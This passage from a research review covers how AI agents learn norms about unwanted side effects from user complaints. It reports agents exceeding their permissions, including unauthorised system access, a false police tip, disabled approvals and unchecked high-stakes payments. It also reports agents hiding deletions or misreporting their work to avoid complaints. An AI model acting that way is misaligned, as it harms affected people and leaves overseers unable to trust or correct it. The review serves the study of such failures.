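|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| Relevant memories from Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope and checks | 70.1% |

Agents failed 45 percent of the checks even when they could see every rule. Removing irrelevant rules made almost no difference, so those rules were not the main distraction. Some agents acknowledged the correction, or even repeated it in their plan, but did not apply it in the finished work. Others recognised the preference but treated it as less important than the task. Zhou and colleagues call this failure to follow visible rules the *access–compliance gap*.

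The result seems to conflict with the tests by Qu and colleagues, in which coding agents almost always respected a boundary stated in the prompt. This could be because Qu and colleagues told agents what they were allowed to do, while several of the new checks required extra work, such as cleaning up before finishing, which is easy to miss in a long task. Zhou and colleagues also chose preferences that had repeatedly caused trouble, so the percentages describe one user's more persistent complaints. Agents may comply more often with typical requests.

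### Tests on later tasks

In a larger experiment, simulated users corrected agents during one set of tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had stored and tested the systems on new tasks without further corrections. They used ClawArena, where agents work with files that change over time, and the travel-planning part of a benchmark called MemoryArena. Each of the three simulated users had a private list of preferences, with conditions and exceptions.

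The table shows how often the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems. The third column of figures gives the results when the agent saw all the rules in TellOnce's library as plain text, without any checks.

| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
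| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the lowest rate in every row, and the agents did their tasks about as well as with the other systems. In the travel tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from clearly written rules rather than from the checks. On ClawArena, clear rules also helped the two GPT models more than the checks did, but Haiku hardly improved until the system checked its work. So how a system writes down a complaint matters a great deal, and checks matter most when an agent is poor at following what it reads. Even with clear rules and checks, agents broke a preference in at least a third of the ClawArena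 rounds.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the parts of TellOnce separately. Out of 192 instructions, it correctly stored none of the 48 temporary ones and faithfully captured 105 of the 120 that should have lasted. In another test, it rejected 19 of 31 rules as impossible to check from what it could observe, and built fully working checks for 8 of the other 12. An agent would therefore have to rely on plain guidance for a large share of real complaints.

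Finding the right rule also gets harder as the library grows. TellOnce selected 93 percent of the rules relevant to a task when the library held 47 rules, and 80 percent when it held 497. If storage and retrieval errors are independent, the chance that it stores a complaint faithfully and then finds it in the larger library is about $0.875\times0.8=0.7$.

The use of simulated users is another reason for caution, because a system that learns from simulated complaints may do worse with real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with five real researchers at 790 points in past conversations. The simulator complained at 95 percent of the points where the person had complained and stayed silent at 94 percent of the others. But it identified the preference behind the person's complaint only 67 percent of the time, so the content of real complaints is evidently harder to predict than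 their timing.

Stored preferences can also be combined with a score. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) keep the language model fixed but learn which stored preferences to show it. If the user's next message contains a word like "incorrect", it counts against the preferences just shown to the model, while "thanks" counts in their favour. Since a bad answer may have nothing to do with those preferences, the system reduces the penalty when they were relevant to the question. Without this step, its estimates of what the user wanted drifted badly. The method solved about as many maths and coding problems as a strong alternative, with less effort from the simulated user. The preferences concerned style, such as showing each step in algebra.

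### Training the model on the user's next message

A developer can also change the model itself. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that models can often fix a reply after the user complains, and they use this ability as a source of training data.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it gives every possible token a probability. After the user has responded, the method shows the same model the original conversation again, this time with the user's next message included as guidance. The model doesn't write a new reply. It only calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the old one. If $x$ is the conversation, $o$ the user's next message and $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the reply, the score for that token is

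$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. This is called *self-distillation*, because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the first three scores might be:

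| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| comma | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The answer was fine, so its score is positive. The comma gets a large penalty because the model should have stopped there. The penalty on "water" is small, since an explanation is the natural way to continue after a comma. After training, the model is more likely to stop after "YES". If the user had only said "wrong", it would have been unclear whether they objected to the answer or its length.

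The instruction to use the complaint as guidance is essential. If the model only had to guess which reply had led to a complaint about length, it would favour a long one, because people make that complaint after long replies.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations between people and older versions of ChatGPT. For one model, Qwen3-8B, they compared conversations selected for signs of feedback with the same number picked at random.

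| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and with random conversations some scores fell slightly. Still, it is notable that raw conversations helped at all, because training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Users had complained about many of those replies, and imitation teaches a model to repeat them.

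The method can also adapt a model to one person. A simulated user preferred short, casual answers that a beginner could follow. A judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 percent after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly unlearned the old ones. Unrelated messages had little effect. For example, when the user asked for an email and then posed a multiplication problem, the scores were close to zero.

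### Training on rewritten replies

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes *reinforcement learning from human interaction*. This method also learns from real conversations, but it has the model revise the reply that disappointed the user, following the user's feedback. The model then trains on the pair, learning to prefer the revised reply to the original. It also sees a short summary of what this user has liked in the past. In a second version, which needs no complaint, the model writes 64 replies to a request, a scoring model picks the best and worst for that user, and the model learns from the difference.

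Jin and colleagues found that, in more than a million ChatGPT conversations, users tried again with some feedback in 26.5 percent of their messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25 percent. Ten people compared the trained models with the original Llama 3.1 8B. They preferred the version trained on rewrites 72.6 percent of the time and the version trained with scores 74.0 percent of the time. In another test, simulated users pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong without correcting it. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

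Training on rewrites improved the results with users by 23.4 points when a scoring model removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without this filtering. Jin and colleagues count feedback that departs from common expectations as one kind of noise. That makes sense for general helpfulness, but it could be a problem for learning side-effect norms, because a user's most useful complaint may be about something most people wouldn't mind. For example, if a team needs its temporary files for an audit, a filter based on common expectations might discard its complaint that an agent deleted them.

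Neither training method has been shown to reduce side effects. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested style, instruction following and general ability, and Jin and colleagues tested personalisation, instruction following and reasoning. Of the language-model experiments described so far in this section, the TellOnce diagnostic gives the clearest evidence about side effects, but its results combine leftover files with workflow and style.

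Self-distillation could in principle also work for actions. If a user asks why the agent deleted the logs, the model should give the deletion command a lower probability once it has seen that question, and training would make the command less likely in future. But the method uses only the user's next message. If the user notices the missing logs a week later, the complaint appears in a different conversation, and someone first has to connect it with the deletion.

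### How developers train against destructive actions

Developers train models directly against some side effects. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while the agent was working. So it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This training targets a side-effect norm of leaving other people's changes alone. The reward depended on whether the edits survived, so the model didn't have to interpret a complaint.

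Later models did not improve steadily. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about files that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted, cites OpenAI's own figures for destructive behaviour in simulated use, which were 0.019 percent for Sol and 0.003 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes broader training for the next model. OpenAI penalised unauthorised actions during training and taught Astra to take care with actions that have serious consequences. It also taught the model to follow a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. In simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing tasks, the rates of harmful outcomes were:

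| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, without the written policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any harmful outcome, with the written policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action, without the written policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with the written policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy alone cut Sol's overall rate by more than half, and Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it. Training seems to achieve something that instructions don't. But Astra is also a more capable model, so training may not explain the whole difference.

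OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and looked for behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". This criterion is close to the definition of a serious negative side effect, except that a language model, rather than the user, judged what the user would mind. The model flagged 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. In one of them, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

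The training has clear limits. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Like the agents Qu and colleagues tested, it crossed a stated boundary far less often than one it had to infer.

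Users' reports play a smaller part in this work. OpenAI tests Astra's factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged errors, but its account of training against unauthorised actions mentions no such reports. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included informal reports from pilot use and a test of destructive behaviour that reran parts of Claude Code transcripts. Both companies used people's experience to evaluate a model. Cursor goes further by training Composer on users' dissatisfied messages, though it mainly measures how useful the edits are. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has solved the problem of unwanted actions, and Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

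### Choosing between stored rules and training

A stored rule can take effect within the same session, as soon as the system has prepared it. Adapting the model to one simulated user took dozens of interactions. That delay is acceptable for a complaint about long answers, but someone who has just lost a file will want a faster fix. Changing a shared model takes longer still, because the developer has to collect complaints, train on them and test the result.

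A complaint stored as a rule is easier to reverse than one used to train the model, because a user can read the rule and delete it, while nobody can point to the part of a trained model that holds a particular complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that opposite feedback can reverse a preference, but the user has to notice the problem and supply that feedback. The developer could also restore an earlier version of the model, but that would erase everything it had learned since.

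TellOnce keeps quotations from the user, which may reveal a lot about a private project, and sends parts of the agent's work to a second model for checking. However, the user can inspect its rules, which stay in a known place. Training on conversations requires the developer to collect them, and removing one person's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting a rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that such training needs transparency, consent and rules about how developers use the data.

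Training a shared model on complaints is riskier than adding rules to one person's library, because a mistake affects every user instead of only that person's work. Even correct complaints can conflict. Among 5,000 users whom Jin and colleagues studied, 50 percent preferred full answers and 36 percent preferred concise ones, so training everyone's model towards the majority would make it worse for the 36 percent. Some feedback may also be malicious, and self-distillation can't distinguish an honest complaint from an attempt to make the model behave unsafely. A person who repeated such attempts could gradually change a model that others rely on.

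A large advantage of training is that it can protect people who have never complained. A new user's rule library is empty, so stored rules can't prevent the first harm. Almost nobody wants an agent to delete the only copy of a file, and a developer can train that norm into a shared model before release. Whether to keep debug files depends on the person and the project, so a stored rule suits that preference better.

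## Effects that draw no reaction, and reactions that mislead

An agent that learns from reactions learns nothing about a side effect that nobody reacts to. It can also learn the wrong thing from the reactions it does get, because people respond to bad luck as well as to carelessness, and the agent can affect what people see.

### What a record of complaints leaves out

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for developers' objections in 20,574 sessions with coding agents, some of them from SWE-chat. A language model read each session and marked where the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second check discarded almost half of these episodes because the evidence did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent genuine.

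In 10.2 percent of the episodes, the agent did more than the developer asked. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it, and others added infrastructure that nobody had requested. The share of episodes involving side effects is probably higher, because the most common problem, breaking an explicit constraint (38.3 percent), includes unauthorised changes to cloud services.

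Only 9.33 percent of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer explicitly objected. The developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 percent. These figures may understate how often agents correct themselves, because the data include an episode only if the developer objected. An agent that restores a file before anyone notices never appears. Not all the episodes without a visible resolution are failures, since developers are more likely to report that something is broken than to confirm that it works.

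The study could not detect silent rejection, where a developer deletes unwanted code or undoes a change without mentioning it, because the conversation then contains no objection. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide small coding errors more often than overreach, which tends to provoke a comment. But developers took over in 13.3 percent of the resolved cases of overreach, a larger share than for any other problem. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent what to reverse. Other developers may have undone overreach without commenting, and the study would have missed those cases.

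People also object less when they watch less. Developers tend to follow an agent closely in a code editor, where the study found 0.132 episodes per developer message. It found 0.051 on the command line, where developers delegate larger tasks. Yet when command-line agents caused damage, it affected external systems in 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.6 percent in editors. The lower rate of objections may therefore reflect weaker supervision as well as fewer mistakes.

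Some tools treat this silence as evidence of what people want. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) turns recorded sessions into simulated users who can respond to new agents. It infers what each user wanted partly from outcomes the user "implicitly accepted". This is reasonable when the user looked at the result, since not objecting is then weak approval. But if the original agent deleted a file and the user never found out, the simulated user may accept the same deletion from a new agent.

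### People who cannot object

Sometimes nobody affected by an action could have objected. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records listed the tip as spam and that it never reached the police.

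The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. They then objected strongly, pointing out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Their earlier silence was not evidence of whether they minded, because they did not yet know about the tip.

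Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

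Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It notified each government agency involved, which gave the agencies a chance to react. Without notice, a website owner might see an odd entry in a server log but would have no obvious way to tell the agent's developer about it.

A developer can also search for harm without waiting for a complaint. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in some transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review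 the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar severity.

These searches found harm the developer had not known about, but they depend on someone knowing what to look for. A public internet address is easier to scan for than a change that would upset a particular family or office. A transcript also shows only what the agent did, so to find out whether the people affected mind, the developer usually has to tell them.

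Slow harm is hard to learn from even when people can complain. Suppose a coding agent adds half a second to a project's tests with each change it makes. After 200 changes, the tests take 100 seconds longer. No single change was worth complaining about, and when somebody finally complains, the latest change is no worse than the other 199. An agent that blames only its latest change will learn the wrong lesson. To learn the right one, it would have to measure the total delay and connect the complaint with all 200 changes.

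### How often different people report the same problem

When people can complain, some do so much more than others. City services show this well, because residents of different neighbourhoods report similar problems to the same office. New York's 311 service, for example, receives over three million reports a year about things like potholes and fallen trees.

Counting reports does not show how often people report, because a neighbourhood with few reports might have few problems or many that nobody mentions. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate the two by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the branch is there. How soon other people report the same branch then shows how quickly residents report such things. If $m_i$ is the number of further reports about incident $i$,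 and $d_i$ is the number of days between the first report and the inspection, the simplest estimate of the reporting rate is

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

Suppose ten branches lie on the ground for a combined 40 days after their first reports, and residents send eight further reports. The rate is $8/40=0.2$ reports per branch per day, so the average delay before a first report is $1/0.2=5$ days.

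Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. The table shows the estimated average delay before anyone reports a problem of the same kind and seriousness.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Problem with roots, sewers or pavements | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

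Residents reported hazards much faster than root problems, which are often underground. But for each kind of problem, people in Queens took about twice as long to report it as people in Manhattan. Between smaller areas, reporting times differed by as much as threefold. Reporting was faster in areas with higher population density, higher incomes, or larger shares of college graduates or white residents. The most dangerous problems took up to two days to resolve in Manhattan and up to 14 in Queens, although slower inspections and repairs also contributed to that gap.

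Now suppose a company runs delivery robots in both boroughs, and the damage they do stays visible for ten days. If residents report it at the rates that Liu and colleagues found, the chance that anyone reports a given incident in that time is

$$1-e^{-10\lambda}$$

Dividing the number of reported incidents by the chance that an incident is reported gives an estimate of how many occurred. The numbers of reported incidents here are invented.

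| Harm | Incidents reported | Chance of a report | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged trees in Manhattan | 60 | 47% | 129 |
| Damaged trees in Queens | 45 | 28% | 162 |
| Damaged roots in Queens | 10 | 4.4% | 226 |

The correction reverses the order. If the company went by estimated incidents instead of reports, it would deal with roots in Queens before trees in Manhattan, unless damage to a root matters much less than damage to a tree.

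The last estimate is the least reliable. One extra report would add about 23 incidents to it, and if the true reporting delay were twice as long, the estimate would be about 447. The correction can't detect a harm that nobody reports, because zero reports divided by any reporting rate is still zero.

The method also needs several people to notice the same incident independently. Liu and colleagues think it could work for software bugs that many users encounter, but not for private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. Deleting a personal file is also a private harm, because usually only the owner would notice it was gone. For private harms, a developer could instead contact a random sample of users who have not complained, show them what the agent changed and ask whether they mind. New York's parks department was considering a similar approach, sending inspectors to areas where people report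 less.

### When luck decides who complains

Suppose a coding agent checks that a folder has a backup before deleting it, but the backup turns out to be corrupt. Another agent deletes a folder nobody needs without checking for a backup. The first agent's user complains and the second agent's user doesn't, although the second agent was more careless. People tend to judge decisions by their results, a habit that Baron and Hershey called *outcome bias* in 1988.

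Careless behaviour can go unpunished for a long time. If each unchecked deletion has a 5 percent chance of destroying something important, an agent that makes 20 of them has a 36 percent chance of causing no harm.

Agents that write notes about what went wrong can also let bad luck influence later runs. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this in 256 synthetic worlds with eleven language models. Each world had a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools for doing it. A log of past runs showed that one tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent. In the latest run, an agent had used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. The researcher assigned this result, so it was not evidence of whether the choice had been sensible.

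A model wrote a lesson from that run for future use. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It was given the full log, the result of the latest run and one stored note, which was either a lesson or an irrelevant fact. The table shows how often the model chose the less reliable tool.

| Latest run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
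| The better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| The worse tool succeeded by chance | 0.4% | 0.3% |

A lesson from an unlucky failure therefore led some models to abandon a good tool, even though the log they could see still showed that it was better. A lucky success had almost no effect. Nakayashiki did not establish why the effects differed. Lessons written after a failure were supposed to include recovery procedures, which may have encouraged advice to do something different. In three examples Nakayashiki examined, the lesson was to switch tools after an error *during* a run, but the model in the next session applied it to its first choice in a new run.

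Some of the 11.6 percent may not be mistakes. In half of the worlds, where the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by about 4 percentage points after allowing for the irrelevant note. In the other half, where one could reasonably infer from a recent failure that the tool currently had a fault, the rise was about 18 points.

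Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time. The second used the same wording after successes as after failures, and let the model say nothing needed to change. This table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

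| Model | Original instructions | Added note | Same instruction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The five models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed little or no effect, and three of them never chose the worse tool after any run with the better one. The problem is therefore avoidable, but neither change to the instructions fixed it for every model.

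The experiment involved unreliable tools rather than side effects, and no human complained, but a rule stored after a complaint could fail in the same way. After the corrupt backup, an agent might conclude that checking backups is pointless, when the better lesson is to check that they open. Lucky carelessness can still be harmful, despite the asymmetry. In the experiment, the log showed that the lucky tool was unreliable. An agent that deletes folders without checking may have no such record, and if nobody complains, nothing prompts it to write a lesson.

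### When an agent gains from fewer complaints

Luck distorts people's reactions, and so can an agent that loses points for complaints, because it has a reason to prevent them. Wichers's agent prevented complaints with its electric fence. An agent can also prevent them by hiding the harm.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for people who see only part of what an agent does. In one example, an assistant tries to install software and the installation fails. The assistant can discard the error message, leaving a clean log. The user can't tell from a clean log whether nothing went wrong or the assistant hid a failure. An optimistic user rates the clean log more highly than one that shows the error, so training on their ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors.

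More generally, let $G(\xi)$ be the true value of a run $\xi$ to the user, and let $O(\xi)$ be what the user sees of it. If $B(\xi'\mid O(\xi))$ is the probability the user gives to each run $\xi'$ that could have looked like this, then the run appears to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)=\sum_{\xi'}B(\xi'\mid O(\xi))\,G(\xi')$$

Training on the user's ratings raises $G_{\text{obs}}$ but may not raise $G$. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever gets a high rating.

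For example, suppose a coding task is worth 20 points to a user, minus 1 for each minute it takes and minus 15 if the agent deletes files the user needs. The user sees how long the task takes and reads the log. They think there is a 10 percent chance that a clean log hides a deletion, so a run that deletes nothing seems worth 1.5 points less to them than it really is.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
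|---|---|---|
| Works carefully for 14 minutes | 6 | 4.5 |
| Does the same, then spends a minute proving that it deleted nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Finishes in 10 minutes by deleting files, and the log shows it | −5 | −5 |
| Does the same, but hides the deletion | −5 | 8.5 |

The first run is best for the user, but the last one gets the highest rating. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent makes the user overestimate the value of its work. If the agent could not hide the deletion, the second run would get the highest rating. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent does something that leaves the user worse off in order to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues proved that, if the same run always looks the same to the user, at least one of these two problems occurs whenever such training fails to find the best behaviour. The result assumes unlimited ratings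 and a user whose choices follow their beliefs about what happened.

A more suspicious user changes the agent's incentive but doesn't remove it. If this user thought that more than a third of clean logs came from runs with a hidden deletion, hiding one would no longer be worthwhile, and the agent would do best to spend the extra minute on proof. The gap between true and apparent value would disappear only if the user knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it.

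Lang and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in small experiments and cite other studies from 2024 in which language models became deceptive after training on feedback from people with limited information or time. Tang and colleagues found more recent evidence in ordinary use, where the agent misreported its own work in 22.6 percent of their episodes, for example by claiming that a test or an upload had succeeded. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of episodes fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. These findings don't show that training on complaints caused the misreporting. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers may reward correct code and completed tasks more than honest reports, because honesty is harder to measure.

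An agent can also reduce complaints by changing how people respond. It might reassure users that a deletion was routine, or make complaining more trouble than it is worth. It might even learn to put the harm where people complain least. Suppose a delivery robot can avoid damaging a tree by taking five extra minutes, and its score falls by the equivalent of 15 minutes for each incident that someone reports. With the reporting rates from New York, the expected penalty for damaging a tree is

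$$\begin{aligned}\text{Manhattan: } & 0.47\times 15\approx 7\text{ minutes}\\ \text{Queens: } & 0.28\times 15\approx 4\text{ minutes}\end{aligned}$$

The robot takes the detour in Manhattan and damages the tree in Queens. To behave this way, it only has to learn that damaging the tree is penalized less in Queens. It doesn't need any information about the people in either place.

The company could correct this by dividing each penalty by the local reporting rate, so that one reported incident in Queens would carry a penalty of about 54 minutes. The expected penalty for damaging a tree would then be 15 minutes everywhere. But the robot would gain much more from preventing a single complaint, so the correction could strengthen its incentive to hide damage.

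Lang and colleagues suggest correcting for this differently, by modeling what the user can see. The agent would then treat a good rating for a clean log as evidence about the log rather than about the files. This lets it recover the user's true preferences in some situations, but in others no number of ratings is enough. For instance, if every run the user rates has a clean log, the agent can't learn from the ratings how much the user would mind a deletion. The method also requires the agent to know what the user believes, which is difficult in practice.

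Another option is to ask for the rating later, when more of the consequences are visible. A week after the task, the user may have looked for the missing files, and their rating would then be closer to the true value. But this only helps with harm the user discovers within the week, and it gives the agent a reason to hide harm for longer. The user may also struggle to remember which task caused the problem.

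### Judging the action instead of the result

A reviewer could instead judge what the agent did, without waiting to see how it turned out. The reviewer would object to deleting a folder without checking for a backup even if nobody needed the folder, and could accept a sensible decision that ended badly. The agent would then gain nothing from a lucky outcome or a user who never noticed.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this idea. It used school maths problems to compare language models that learned from whether their final answers were correct with models that learned from feedback on each step. A correct answer reached through a wrong step is like a careless action that happened to do no harm.

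| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Final answers, through a learned scoring model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions and judgements of each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Judging the steps reduced hidden mistakes much more than it reduced wrong answers. But the middle row shows that feedback on results can also lead to sound steps. The scoring model learned to predict from each step whether the final answer would be correct, and in doing so learned to recognise many of the mistakes people would have marked. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may depend on the type of problem. The exact figures are also uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed about which steps were wrong.

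Side effects are harder to judge than arithmetic. The reviewers of the maths solutions had a correct solution to refer to, but a reviewer of a household robot has no list of everything the family minds. The reviewer may approve of the robot throwing away a chipped mug without knowing that it was a present from a grandchild, which only the family's reaction would reveal.

The reviewer also has to see the action. If the agent deletes files through a script that the reviewer doesn't read, or misreports what it did, the reviewer is in the same position as the user with the clean log. Reviewing each step also takes time. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 judgements of steps to cover 1,560 solutions, and a coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one session.

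The robot can learn from the family's distress that the mug mattered. A reviewer can separately decide whether the robot should have asked before throwing it away. If the robot had no reason to think the mug was special, it should remember to keep the mug without concluding that its usual way of clearing rubbish was careless. Nakayashiki added a note asking models to make this distinction themselves, but the results for Qwen and Mistral suggest that some models still need someone else to make it.

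## How far a learned norm carries to new settings, and how to test it

A robot that has learned to keep one chipped mug still has to decide what to do with the next one. That decision depends on the norm's **scope**, the situations it should cover, and people seldom state the scope when they react.

Suppose a coding agent tidies a project and the user writes, "Don't delete my old logs." The complaint fits several norms, which disagree about later cases:

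| What the norm might cover | An old log in another project | Last year's invoices | A temporary file the agent made |
|---|---|---|---|
| These particular logs | may delete | may delete | may delete |
| All the user's old logs | keep | may delete | may delete |
| All the user's old files | keep | keep | may delete |
| Anything the user didn't ask it to delete | keep | keep | keep |

The user would have complained under any of these norms, so the complaint doesn't favour one over another. If each had a 25 percent probability before the complaint, each still does. Other reactions can help narrow them down. Perhaps the user also saw the agent delete a year-old draft and said nothing. If a user who wanted to keep all old files would stay silent only 20 percent of the time, and one who cared only about logs would always stay silent, the two broader norms fall to about 8 percent each and the two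 narrower ones rise to about 42 percent each. The agent still can't tell whether the user meant these logs or all old logs.

If the agent reads the norm too narrowly, it deletes the logs in the next project, and if it reads the norm too broadly, it lets the disk fill up with files nobody wants. These mistakes are rarely equally bad. If recovering from the loss of a log would take the user 60 minutes and deleting an unwanted one takes 1 minute, the agent should delete a doubtful log only if the chance that the user minds is below 1 in 61. So it makes sense to extend a prohibition somewhat further than the evidence supports. By the same reasoning, the agent should extend a permission no further than the user clearly meant.

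### Permissions that spread

People also react when an agent is too careful, for example by telling it to stop asking questions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents learn from this reaction by giving each model 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

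In a new session, the agent received the note and a simulated task with much higher stakes. A language model rated the stakes out of ten, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. Each later task included a good reason to ask the user first or run one more check.

After a user let Claude Sonnet 4.6 delete some test results without asking, the model wrote a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. Its later task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It applied the configuration in all ten runs with the note, but questioned the account in all ten runs without it.

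Across all the later tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1 percent of runs without notes. With notes, the rate was 66 to 81 percent for Sonnet and 35 to 58 percent for Opus, depending on the type of task. The table covers five models on the 200 tasks where the agent should have asked the user. Some agents received a transcript, the full record of the earlier conversation, instead of a note.

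| Unsafe actions | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

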